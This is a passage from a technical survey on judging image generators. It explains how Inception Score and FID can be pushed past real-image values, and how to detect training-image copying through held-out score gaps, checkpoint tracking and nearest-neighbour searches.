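The gap in IS is wider. Vashist and colleagues report 330.9, 331.8 and 331.7 for the three training subsets, against 232.2 for the validation images. Sample size does not explain the gap, because the score hardly changed between 10,000 and 50,000 images. An obvious explanation is that Inception was trained to classify these same training images, so it is more confident about them than about images it was not trained on.

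The entropies support part of this explanation. The entropy of the average list cannot exceed 9.97 bits, so an IS of 332 requires an average entropy per image of at most 1.59 bits, compared with the 1.97 bits that Barratt and Sharma measured on validation images. A more even mix of classes cannot explain this gap, so the classifier must be more certain about the training images. The figures do not show why. The training photographs may be slightly easier to recognise, or the two teams may have cropped or grouped the images differently. Scoring both sets with a classifier trained on neither would settle the question.

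Scoring real images gives an author two reference values for each score. On ImageNet, with 50,000 images, validation images, which the generator has not learned from, have an FID of 1.68 and an IS of 232, while training images have an FID of 0.85 and an IS of 332. Before Yang and colleagues did any training of their own, the generators they compared had an IS between 257 and 319, higher than the validation images but lower than the training images.

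### Scores better than real images

Barratt and Sharma give an example in which the true distribution's IS is far from the best possible. Each "image" is a single number. Half the numbers come from a bell curve centred on −1 and half from one centred on 1, both with a variance of 2, and an ideal classifier estimates which curve each number came from. The curves overlap heavily, so the classifier is often uncertain and the true distribution scores only about 1.22. A generator that spreads its numbers evenly between −100 and 100 scores about 1.97, because the classifier is almost certain about numbers far from zero. A generator that produces only huge positive and huge negative numbers, in equal shares, reaches the maximum of 2.

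Barratt and Sharma adjusted the pixels of samples from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, using the method that had raised random images to an Inception Score (IS) of 986. The adjusted samples scored 900.15, about four times the score of real ImageNet photographs, but looked no more natural than the original samples.

FID is also easy to push below the value that real images get. Chen started from 512 small images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception mean and covariance were close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs from outside the reference set. The same method on CIFAR-10 gave 31.1, compared with 76.0 for real images.

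Chen also built a set of 2,500 feature vectors directly, without extracting them from images. The vectors formed two clusters, unlike the real features, but had the same mean and covariance as the reference. Their FID was 0.003, compared with 19.5 for real held-out images. In both experiments Chen fitted the set to the same reference used for scoring, so the low FID comes from a kind of overfitting in which nothing resembles a training image.

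Yang and colleagues turned FID into a training objective for whole generators, a method they call FD-loss. The obstacle is that a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, while one training step can handle about a thousand. Their solution is to keep running averages over many steps. At each step the generator makes 1,024 images. The method averages their features to get $\mu_{\text{batch}}$, and averages the products of the features to get $M_{\text{batch}}$. It then updates

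$$\mu_t = \beta\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}}, \qquad C_t = M_t - \mu_t\mu_t^{\top}$$

The method computes the FID between the generator's running mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $C_t$ and the stored mean and covariance of the training set. It then adjusts the generator to lower this FID, treating everything except the newest 1,024 images as fixed. With a decay rate of β = 0.999, the running averages reflect about the last thousand steps, or a million images. On a small version of the one-step generator, FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81, but it rose to 3.84 when only the current batch was used. On the largest version, FID fell from 2.29 to 0.72, which is lower than the 0.85 for 50,000 real training images.

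During this extra training the generator receives only the stored means and covariances, not real images. It therefore cannot learn to copy individual photographs at this stage, though the training could in principle bring out images it had already memorised. The improvement in FID also overstates the improvement in the pictures. When Yang and colleagues applied the same method to features from SigLIP 2, a newer network trained on images with captions, the resulting model had an FID of 7.71, yet its objects were better formed than those of the model with 0.81. In a stress test, they used a learning rate 100 times the usual one and optimised the Inception scores as hard as they could. The model reached an IS of 660 and an FID of 2.09, but its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

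Generators that were not trained on FID also pass the floor. In the same comparison, several released models had FIDs between 1.0 and 1.5, against 1.68 for the validation images. Yang and colleagues then asked people to compare unlabelled grids of nine images from the same class and pick the one with higher visual fidelity. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes, some comparing generators with real photographs and some comparing generators before and after FD-loss. Every generator compared with real photographs lost more often than it won. The panel was small, but people could notice flaws that Inception misses. This kind of test would not catch a model that copies its training images, because its samples would be real photographs.

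### Dividing by the validation score

FID values from different networks are on very different scales. The validation images have a Fréchet distance of 1.68 from the training set on Inception, 14.19 on DINOv2 (a network trained without labels) and 0.04 on MAE (a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images). To make them comparable, Yang and colleagues divide a generator's distance by the distance of the validation images on the same network. For a network φ, with generated images $\mathcal{G}$, training images $\mathcal{T}$ and validation images $\mathcal{V}$, the ratio is

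$$\mathrm{FDr}_{\varphi}(\mathcal{G}) = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_{\varphi}(\mathcal{G}, \mathcal{T})}{\mathrm{FD}_{\varphi}(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{T})}$$

Validation images have a ratio of exactly 1. Yang and colleagues interpret a ratio of 2 as twice the perceptual distance between validation images and the training set. But FID is a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 is closer to 1.4 times the distance, and both numbers include sampling noise. Yang and colleagues also average the ratio over six networks to get a single number, FDr⁶, which is much harder to score well on than FID. The lowest FDr⁶ among released generators was 3.04, even though that model's FID of 1.17 was well below the validation images' 1.68.

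A model can still get a better, lower ratio by copying its training images, even though the reference is a set of real images. If a model reproduced the whole training set, its distance and ratio would both shrink towards zero as the sample grew. At the usual 50,000 images, noise keeps the ratio at about 0.5. The table gives the ratio on Inception features for the real and generated sets discussed so far. The figures for training images come from Vashist and colleagues, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues.

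| Images scored against the ImageNet training set | FID | FDr on Inception |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 different training images | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 training images, each used five times | 3.47 | 2.07 |
| pMF-H, the one-step generator | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| pMF-H after FD-loss on Inception features | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The set made of 10,000 repeated photographs consists entirely of copies, yet it scores worse than both the validation images and the original pMF-H. Vashist and colleagues also tried 20,000 distinct images, which gave an FID of 1.82, still above the validation score, and 30,000, which gave 1.29. A model that memorised a modest part of its training set could therefore score worse than the reference and look mediocre, so a poor score does not rule out copying. Nor does beating the reference prove copying, since pMF-H improved from 1.37 to 0.43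 with access only to averages.

The ratio is more informative on a network that nobody has optimised for. Yang and colleagues kept CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, out of all their training. At 256 by 256 pixels, the lowest CLIP ratio among the generators they compared, including those with the best FIDs, was 5.68. A full replay model should score below 1 on CLIP too, because its distance from the training set is only sampling noise. If a generator scored below 1 on CLIP, it would be worth comparing its samples with their nearest training images before treating the score as an improvement.

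## Comparing scores against training images and held-out images

The second check scores one batch of generated images twice, once against training images and once against held-out images from the same source. A generator that has learned the source should produce images about equally far from both sets, while one that copies should produce images closer to the training set. The gap is the held-out distance minus the training distance, and a clearly positive gap is a sign of overfitting.

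For the replayed CIFAR-10 training set that Gulrajani and colleagues scored, FID was 5.63 against test images and 0.51 against training images, a gap of 5.12. Some of that gap comes from the sizes of the two sets. The test set is only a fifth the size of the training set, and FID is higher against a smaller set whatever the generator does. Going by the noise that Chen measured between sets of real CIFAR-10 images, set size accounts for about 2 of the 5 points. The two sets should therefore be equally large:

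1. Set aside the held-out images before training.
2. Draw a random sample of training images, as many as there are held-out images and with the same mix of classes.
3. Compute the distance from the generated images to each set, using the same generated images and the same code both times.
4. Subtract the training distance from the held-out distance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other random samples of training images to see how much the gap varies by chance.

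The gap between IS on training images and IS on held-out images is zero for every generator, including the replay model, because the formula uses no real images. An author can still compute IS on the real training images and on the real held-out images, but those two reference values do not measure how close the generated images are to either set.

### An early test with real photographs

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, tested whether the gap grows with copying. Instead of a generator's output, they used sets of real photographs of faces and bedrooms. Each set mixed training images with images that were in neither the training set nor the held-out validation set, and they raised the share of training images step by step. They measured the gap for each mixture as its distance to the validation set minus its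 distance to the training set, using features from an image classifier.

The gap grew with the overlap for three measures: MMD, the Wasserstein distance and the 1-nearest-neighbour test. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that images would have to move in feature space to turn one set into the other. The 1-nearest-neighbour test pools equal numbers of real and generated images and checks how often an image's nearest neighbour comes from its own set. This rate is about 50% when both sets come from the same distribution, and 0% when the generated images are exact copies of the real ones, because every image's nearest neighbour is then its copy in the other set.

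Two scores did not respond, a rescaled IS and the Mode Score. The rescaled IS cannot respond, for the reason already given. The Mode Score multiplies IS by a penalty for getting the mix of classes wrong. It uses real images only through their average class probabilities, which hardly differ between two random samples. If half the generated images are cats and 51% of the training images are cats, the penalty is 0.02%. Xu and colleagues suggest a different reason, that ImageNet's classes suit neither faces nor bedrooms.

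Xu and colleagues' test was easier than the real task in two ways. First, the stand-in sets contained only real photographs, so only overlap could separate the two distances, whereas a trained generator has other flaws that affect both. Second, the mixtures contained the same training images that were used as the reference. The face dataset has more than 200,000 images, and the sets normally held 2,000. If a model reproduced 200,000 training faces at random, a sample of 2,000 would include only about 1% of any 2,000 training images chosen as the reference. When Xu and colleagues examined two kinds of trained GAN, they found overfitting only when there were very few training images.

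### Diffusion models with nearly equal scores

Marion and Wu looked at the same two distances in diffusion models in May 2026. They trained on the first 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 images of CIFAR-10, and in other runs varied the network from 3 million to 201 million parameters. Throughout training they computed FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance against both the model's own training images and 5,120 test images. The sliced Wasserstein distance compares two sets of features along many single directions and averages the results. They counted a sample as a copy if its similarity to some training image exceeded 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, in the feature space of a network built to detect copied pictures.

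They had expected both distances to fall while the model was learning and to rise once it began to copy. But the training and test distances stayed almost equal throughout, even as the model went from producing new images to producing copies. The model's loss on test images, a rough measure of held-out likelihood, did diverge from its loss on training images when copying began, so the model was overfitting in the ordinary sense even though its FID gap stayed small.

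Marion and Wu explain this by the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. Training and test images come from the same distribution, so the two sets are close together, and anything far from one must be about as far from the other. FID is a squared distance, so the rule applies to its square root:

$$\Big|\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(G,H)}-\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(G,T)}\Big| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(T,H)}$$

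Suppose the FID between the training and held-out images is 1. Because the square root of FID satisfies the triangle inequality, a generator with an FID of 100 against the training images must score between 81 and 121 against the held-out images. For a generator with an FID of 4 against the training images, the range is 1 to 9. The relative gap between the two scores must therefore be small for a poor generator but can be large for a good one.

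### How large a gap to expect

A short calculation gives the expected gap as well as its limit. Take a single feature with variance $s^2$, a training set of $N$ images and a held-out set of the same size. By chance, the training mean is off from the true mean by some amount $e$ and the held-out mean by some amount $f$. The expected square of each is $s^2/N$. Suppose a share $r$ of the generated images are random copies of training images and the rest are new samples from the true distribution. Apart from noise that affects both scores equally, the mean of the generated images is then off by $re$. Its squared distance from the training mean is $(1-r)^2e^2$, and its squared distance from the held-out mean is $r^2e^2+f^2$ on average. The expected gap is

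$$\frac{s^2}{N}\Big[r^2+1-(1-r)^2\Big]=\frac{2rs^2}{N}$$

The quantity $2s^2/N$ is the expected squared distance between the training mean and the held-out mean, so the gap is the share of copies, $r$, times that squared distance. The covariance part of FID behaves roughly the same way, so the FID gap is about $r$ times the FID between the training set and an equally large held-out set. The result also holds if both reference sets are smaller random samples of equal size, with $N$ still the size of the whole training set.

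Chen's measurements on CIFAR-10 and those of Vashist and colleagues on ImageNet then give these rough values:

| Training images | Gap if every sample is a copy | Gap if 1% are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (CIFAR-10) | 24 | 0.24 |
| 25,000 (CIFAR-10) | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 million (ImageNet) | 0.07 | 0.0007 |

The larger the training set, the smaller the gap that copying creates between training and held-out FID. Chalcroft found that the FID between two random sets of 10,000 chest X-rays varied by about 0.016 from draw to draw, so a gap of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 would probably be indistinguishable from sampling noise. ImageNet's validation photographs also differ from its training photographs by about 0.8 in FID beyond sampling noise. A generator that matched the training distribution perfectly and copied nothing would therefore show a gap of about 0.8, more than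 ten times what complete copying would add.

For training sets of ordinary size, the calculation supports Marion and Wu. The support is less clear for their smallest set of 2,048 images, where complete copying should open a gap of over 20 points. Their reference sets differed in size, and for each one they generated as many images as it held. By Chen's figures, a generator making only new images would score about 24 against 2,048 training images and about 10 against 5,120 test images, from noise alone. A generator making only copies would score about 12 against the training images and 22 against the test images. The gap, test score minus training score, would therefore move from −14 to +10 as copying spread, and would be zero when about 60% of samples were copies. If the model's other flaws added 100 points to both scores, differences of this size would be easy to overlook. Repeating the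 experiment with reference sets of equal size would show whether the gap is useful for small training sets.

### When copying begins

A generator usually reaches good quality before it starts to copy its training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and computed FID against 10,000 test images. They identified copies by comparing each generated image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images.

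In a network with 4 million parameters, FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. It then stayed flat while the model was still producing no copies of its training images. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 5 million for 16,384. With fewer than about 330 images, copying would start before FID reached its minimum. The training and test losses separated some time before the first copies appeared, so comparing them gave an earlier warning than counting copies.

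The function that exactly minimises a diffusion model's training loss pulls every slightly noisy picture towards a single training image, and it has to change sharply around each one. Copying is delayed because neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first and sharp detail later. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) analysed a simplified model and found that the time needed to learn this detail grows in proportion to the number of training images. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that all models had seen each image equally often. Larger training sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size, so the number of times a model sees each image does not fully explain the delay.

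*From Modes to Memories* reports consistent results from five models trained for 15,000 steps each on nested subsets of CIFAR-10. With 100 or 500 training images, between 52% and 100% of samples were copies. With 2,000 images, 4 of 50,000 samples were copies, and with 10,000 or more there were none.

The 300 steps per image figure does not apply to other set-ups. Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. On synthetic data, they found that Adam, the optimiser in most diffusion training, goes through the same stages in far fewer steps. They also found that doubling the network's width roughly halved the time to the first copies. Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps. In their runs, larger networks also produced better images at their best point, so choosing a network for its FID may also mean choosing one that copies sooner.

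### What FID does once copying has begun

FID can rise after copying begins, as it did for the model with 16,384 training images in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*. Favero and colleagues report what is apparently the same experiment, on a network with about half a billion parameters. They computed FID against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 training and test images. It was lowest, at 5.4, at the onset of copying, when none of the samples were copies yet. They too attribute the later rise to lost variety, since the model was trained on only 27% of the reference images.

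That explanation is incomplete. By Chen's noise figures, a model that reproduced all 16,384 images perfectly would score about 2 against the full dataset, well below 5.4. Only about 1% of this model's samples were copies by the end of the main training run, too few to shift FID much if they were spread over thousands of images. The rise more likely came from a change in the samples that did not count as copies.

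Other experiments also suggest that FID can worsen for a time between learning and copying. Marion and Wu saw FID fall, rise and fall again on CIFAR-10, measured against both training and test images, but could not explain it and did not see it on ImageNet. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026). They trained two networks on 10,000 celebrity faces and compared 50,000 samples from each checkpoint with 50,000 test images. They used the dataset's labels for attributes such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick" to estimate how common each face's combination of attributes was. After FID had settled, but before copying took hold, the models produced too many faces with common combinations. FID rose during this phase in the smaller network, which had 63 million parameters, but not in the larger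 one, which had 109 million.

FID can keep improving while a model overfits. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026) trained a diffusion model on microscope images of plankton for 250 epochs. The loss on validation images reached its minimum at about epoch 100 and then rose slowly, while FID against the same images kept improving. They explain that plankton of one type vary little, so the training and validation images were very similar, and an image that fits the training set too closely still looks much like a validation image. However, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features was 92.4% accurate at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and 88.1% accurate at an overfitted checkpoint with a better FID. They based their evidence of overfitting on the loss and the classifier,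 not on a count of copied images.

The largest change came from the duplication experiment in *From Modes to Memories*, where FID was 26.46 with the copied samples and 4.70 without them. All the copies were of 64 images that had been repeated between 2 and 800 times each in the training set, so each image appeared about 260 times on average in the 50,000 samples. The experiment used the training set as the reference, but test images would have given almost the same score, since they too contain far fewer near-identical pictures. The gap between the two scores would have been close to zero even though a third of the samples were copies.

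These results differ mainly because the models copied different sets of images and the researchers used different reference images. Copies spread over a large, representative training set leave FID low against any set that resembles it, as with the replay model. Heavy copying of a few images raises FID against every reference. When the model learns from a small subset and the reference is the full dataset, complete copying can reduce variety somewhat, but the intermediate stage may reduce it more. A rise in FID late in training is therefore a good reason to look for copies, but the search is still worth doing when FID stays flat or falls.

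### Holding out data and tracking copies during training

The held-out images have to be set aside before training, because a model can't be made to forget images it has learned from. They should also be as difficult as the training images, which a random split achieves better than a separately collected test set, as the 0.8-point difference on ImageNet shows. Near-duplicates across the split shrink the gap between training and held-out scores, since a model that copies a training image then also matches a held-out one.

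Copying may start long after FID has settled, so a score for the final model alone leaves out most of what matters. An author should save checkpoints throughout training and, for each one, plot three things against the number of steps:

- FID against held-out images
- the loss on held-out images, if the model has one
- the share of samples that count as copies

The best checkpoint to release is usually one where FID has levelled off but the held-out loss has not yet begun to rise. In the plankton experiment, the checkpoint with the lowest FID was overfitted.

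Checkpoints also need to be close together. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues warn that an author who means to stop training early can otherwise miss the start of the stage in which the model overproduces common features. A small trial run helps to decide where to put the checkpoints. If a model trained on 2,000 images begins to copy after 20,000 steps, the same network with the same batch size and learning rate should begin at around 500,000 steps on 50,000 images. This estimate assumes that every image appears once. In the duplication experiment, a model trained for 500,000 steps copied the 64 repeated images heavily. An exhaustive search of samples from the control model found hardly anything beyond near-duplicates already in the dataset.

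The copy count needs many samples too. If 10,000 samples contain no copies, the true share of copies could still be as high as about 0.03%. In *From Modes to Memories*, the model trained on 2,000 images produced 4 copies in 50,000 samples. A batch of 10,000 from that model would contain no copies about 45% of the time.

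## Inspecting the nearest training images

The third check puts generated images next to the training images most similar to them, so that readers can judge whether the generator copies. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), the paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues printed grids of generated digits, faces and CIFAR-10 pictures. To show that the model had not memorised its training set, they filled the last column of each grid with the training images nearest to the samples beside them. They stated that the samples were drawn at random.

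*Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) says that the most common way to detect copying is to show generated samples beside their nearest training images. Such figures quickly reveal a generator that copies most of the time. They are much weaker evidence that a generator does not copy, because they cover few samples and the nearest-neighbour search can miss copies.

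### The procedure

1. Draw samples at random, with the settings used for the headline score, and keep all of them. Ten thousand is a reasonable minimum.
2. Search the whole training set, including the mirror images and crops that the generator saw in training.
3. Run the search twice, once on pixels and once on features from a network built to detect copies.
4. Record several nearest training images for each sample, with their distances.
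5. Put held-out images through the same search as a control.
6. Test the search on known copies. Shift, crop or compress 1,000 training images and count how often the search returns the right original.
7. Print one panel of random samples and one of the closest pairs found, with several neighbours for each sample.

Many generators train on randomly mirrored pictures and may reproduce either version, so *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) took flips into account in its search. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, trains on a random square crop of any picture that is not square. Crops take more work to check than flips because a pixel comparison has to try every position of the square, and a picture of 512 by 768 pixels has 257 of them.

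Validation images serve as a control, showing how close a new image normally comes to the training set. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports this control for an ImageNet generator, using the cosine similarity of CLIP features, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity to the nearest training image was 0.850 for generated images and 0.890 for validation images. The generated images were therefore less similar to the training set than the validation images were, and the paper concludes that the model is not memorising.

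An average alone can't support that conclusion. If 1% of the samples were exact copies, with a similarity of 1, and the others averaged 0.8485, the average would still be 0.850. Flaws in generated images also make them less similar to every real photograph, which lowers the average whether or not the model copies. It is more informative to compare the closest pairs, by finding the similarity that only one held-out image in 1,000 exceeds and counting the samples that exceed it. If 350 of 50,000 samples do so, where about 50 would be expected, roughly 300 samples (0.6%) are probably too close to the training set.

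An author with no held-out images left can get a baseline similarity by comparing each training image with its nearest neighbour among the other training images. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) used this baseline in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*. Duplicates in the training set raise the baseline. In their collection of celebrity faces, a small share of the images had a similarity above 0.9 to another image.

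Another control compares each sample's distance to its nearest training image with its distance to its nearest held-out image. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) does this and corrects for the sizes of the two sets, because a larger set usually contains a closer neighbour. With 50,000 training and 10,000 held-out images, a sample from a generator that copied nothing would still have its nearest neighbour in the training set five times out of six. Statistical tests for copying turn this comparison into a p-value.

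### Searching in pixels

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of two images. Nasr and colleagues scale pixel values from 0 to 1, square the difference at every pixel, average the squares and take the square root. On this scale, a picture and a fairly compressed JPEG of it are about 0.02 apart.

Pixel distance misses copies that have shifted slightly. Theis and colleagues showed this on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They cropped the top-left 28 by 28 pixels of each image to make the set to search. They then moved the crop window one pixel down and one to the right, up to four times, and searched for the nearest neighbour of each shifted crop. The shifted crops looked almost the same, but in their examples a shift of two pixels was enough to return a different image. They add that a wrong match becomes more likely as the training set grows. A model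 that stored slightly shifted training images would therefore pass the check, which they call "unfit to detect any but the starkest forms of overfitting".

A search by pixel distance can miss a slightly shifted copy of a picture with fine detail. If a picture consists of alternating black (0) and white (1) vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting a copy by one pixel changes every pixel by 1, so the copy's distance from the original is 1. A plain grey picture is only 0.5 away, so the search ranks it ahead of the copy.

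Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Memories* that the default sampler of the first version of Stable Diffusion often renders memorised images with broken details. A pixel search may miss these damaged copies, and a reader may mistake them for failed new images.

Pixel distance also raises false alarms for plain pictures. When Nasr and colleagues counted every CIFAR-10 sample within 0.05 of a training image as a copy, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. According to *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, pixel distance on aligned face photographs is good at finding faces in the same pose. The neighbour in the figure may therefore be a different person in the same pose, so the figure does not rule out that the model copied another training photograph.

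For Stable Diffusion, Nasr and colleagues found that different pictures with the same grey background could be mistaken for close matches. They therefore divided each image into 16 square tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles. Suppose two product photographs are identical in 15 tiles and differ by 0.6 in the tile containing the product. The distance over the whole image is √(0.36/16) = 0.15, which looks like a close match, but the largest tile distance is 0.6.

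### Searching in features

Features from a pretrained network change little when a picture shifts by a pixel or two. Inception features are a common choice because the evaluator has already computed them for FID. However, Inception is a classifier, so the nearest neighbour in its features tends to be another picture of the same kind of thing. The search therefore flags similar pictures that aren't copies, and it may miss a copied object placed in a new scene.

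Somepalli and colleagues measured how well ten networks find copies. They defined a copy as an image containing an object that appears identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as flips or blur. They built test images with known sources, for example by pasting an object from one photograph into another, or by keeping about a fifth of a photograph and letting a diffusion model paint the rest. They scored the networks by mean average precision, which is 100 when every search ranks all the true sources first. The table gives the results for four networks, including results from a test of whether the networks group birds by species.

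| Network | Pasted object | One fifth kept, rest repainted | Birds of the same species |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD, trained to detect copies | 67.0 | 96.1 | 2.0 |
| DINO, trained without labels | 46.4 | 95.9 | 5.8 |
| Swin, an ImageNet classifier | 24.5 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| CLIP | 20.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

SSCD (self-supervised copy detection) learns from heavily altered versions of the same image. It was best at finding copied objects and worst at grouping birds by species. Both results suit a search for copies, which should match the same object rather than the same kind of object. The Swin classifier and CLIP mostly failed on the repainted pictures. The test did not include Inception or DINOv2, but Swin was trained on the same photographs as Inception, which is also a classifier, and DINO is an earlier version of DINOv2.

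DINO's result also depends on how Somepalli and colleagues compared the features. If a generated picture contains a car from one photograph and a tree from another, an ordinary distance can't be small to both photographs, because the triangle inequality would then make the two unrelated photographs close to each other. Somepalli and colleagues therefore divided each list of features into chunks that describe different parts of the picture, compared the chunks separately and kept the best match. With this method, DINO found more varied matches in Stable Diffusion's output than SSCD, whose matches agreed almost pixel for pixel.

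Copies are harder to detect in small images. For CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues found that neither CLIP features nor SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, could reliably identify them. Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 CIFAR-10 images from a GAN and 50,000 from a diffusion model, then searched for copies using SSCD and, separately, a pixel distance adjusted for each image. The two searches gave very different results, and both missed many copies. For the GAN, the 250 closest pairs from each search hardly overlapped, giving just under 500 distinct pairs in total.

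Ross and colleagues then labelled the pairs by eye as exact copies, looser reconstructions or new images. They stopped after 250 pairs for the GAN and 300 for the diffusion model because pairs further down the ranking no longer looked copied. Other authors could use the same routine. For the GAN, the pixel search found no looser reconstructions but the SSCD search found some, which shows that pixel distance can miss them.

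### Turning a distance into a verdict

Every search returns a nearest image, so an author needs a rule for when that image is close enough to count as a copy. The most common rule is a fixed cut-off. Somepalli and colleagues examined Stable Diffusion images with an SSCD similarity above 0.5, and Huang and colleagues still used 0.5 in 2026. Marion and Wu used 0.6 for their CIFAR-10 models. Because these cut-offs differ, two papers can report different copying rates for the same samples.

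The right cut-off also depends on the data. Somepalli and colleagues found no similarity above 0.65 for an ImageNet diffusion model, and the highest-scoring pairs were very alike but not copies. The closest matches were in classes such as theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas, whose training photographs also resemble one another. A cut-off of 0.5 or 0.6 would have counted some of these matches as copies. But in Stable Diffusion, they saw a great deal of copying above 0.5, though some of it affected only the background.

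A strict cut-off can also miss cases that matter for privacy. Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a recognisable picture of him. They did not count it as a copy because the four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away, and their cut-off was 0.15.

Another rule compares the nearest training image with the second nearest. Bonnaire and colleagues count a sample as a copy if the nearest distance is less than a third of the second-nearest:

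$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} < \frac{1}{3}$$

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* uses the same kind of ratio and credits it to Yoon and colleagues (2023). The ratio handles plain pictures better than a fixed distance cut-off does. Suppose a generated blue sky is 0.060 from its nearest training image and 0.065 from the next. The ratio is 0.92, so the sky does not count as a copy even though both distances are small. A generated car that is 0.07 from its nearest training image and 0.25 from the next has a ratio of 0.28 and counts as a copy, although it is further from its nearest image than the sky is.

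The one-third limit is arbitrary. Nasr and colleagues show a copied car at a distance of 0.07 from its source, with almost all other training images above 0.2. If the second-nearest were exactly 0.2 away, the ratio would be 0.35 and the rule would miss it. They used an adjusted distance instead, which divides by the average distance to the 50 nearest training images:

$$\ell(\hat x, x) = \frac{d(\hat x, x)}{\alpha\,\cdot\,\frac{1}{50}\sum_{y \in S} d(\hat x, y)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

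Here $\hat x$ is the generated image, $x$ is its nearest training image and $S$ is the set of 50 nearest. A value below 1 means the distance to the nearest image is less than half the average distance to the 50. If that average is 0.2 for the car, it scores 0.07/0.1 = 0.70. If the average is 0.08 for the sky, it scores 0.06/0.04 = 1.5.

### Duplicate training images

The ratio rule fails when a training image occurs more than once. Suppose the training set contains two slightly different versions of the car, and the generated car is 0.07 from one and 0.08 from the other. The ratio is 0.88, so the rule treats an obvious copy as new. In the duplication experiment in *From Modes to Memories*, every copy was of a repeated image, so the plain ratio rule would have missed them all.

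The average over 50 neighbours is less sensitive to duplicates, but it still fails when there are many. With one duplicate the car's score rises from 0.70 to 0.72, and with 23 versions in the training set it reaches 1. With 50 or more versions it is 2, worse than the blue sky. Models are also most likely to copy images that occur this often. An author should therefore group near-duplicates before the search and take the second neighbour from a different group. The groups should include mirror images, because a nearly symmetrical picture and its mirror image are near-duplicates.

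While working with CIFAR-10, van den Burg and Williams noticed that certain automobile pictures occur several times in the training set with slight variations. They then recognised the same automobiles in published figures of samples from diffusion models, in a 2020 paper by Ho, Jain and Abbeel and a 2021 paper by Song and colleagues. One automobile appeared twice in a single figure. Both models had excellent IS and FID, and van den Burg and Williams found the matches by chance. A ratio rule that did not account for duplicates would probably have failed to flag these images as copies.

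Stable Diffusion tends to copy images that occur many times in its training set. Somepalli and colleagues counted duplicates in a 12-million-image part of LAION, the public collection of captioned web images that Stable Diffusion learned from. They treated two images as duplicates if their SSCD similarity exceeded 0.95. A random image occurred 11.6 times on average, and an image that Stable Diffusion closely reproduced occurred 34.1 times. Nasr and colleagues most often extracted images that occurred at least 100 times, though they had searched among heavily duplicated images.

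Duplicates explain only part of the copying. Somepalli and colleagues found heavy copying in models trained on a few hundred images that probably included no duplicates. They also point out that, for the same number of training steps, repeating every image 1,000 times should produce the same model as including each once. Uneven repetition matters more, because it trains the model on a few images far more often than the rest.

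### How many samples to inspect

If 1% of a generator's samples are copies of training images, a random panel of 20 samples has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of containing none.

If a share *p* of a model's samples are copies of training images, the chance of finding none among *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no copies are found, setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. Finding no copies among 50 samples therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the share is below about 6%. Ruling out a share of 1% takes about 300 samples with no copies, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

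| Samples with no copies found | Highest plausible share of copies (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% |

These figures assume that the search catches every copy. If it catches only half, the limits double. The test on 1,000 altered training images estimates the fraction it catches, though a generator's copies may differ from the originals in ways the test did not cover.

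Ranking all the samples and printing the closest pairs makes much better use of a large batch. If 1% of 50,000 samples are copies, the batch contains about 500, and a good distance will put many of them at the top of the ranking. Somepalli and colleagues chose their figures for the smaller models from the 20 samples with the highest similarity. The random panel is still useful because the closest pairs show the worst cases rather than typical samples.

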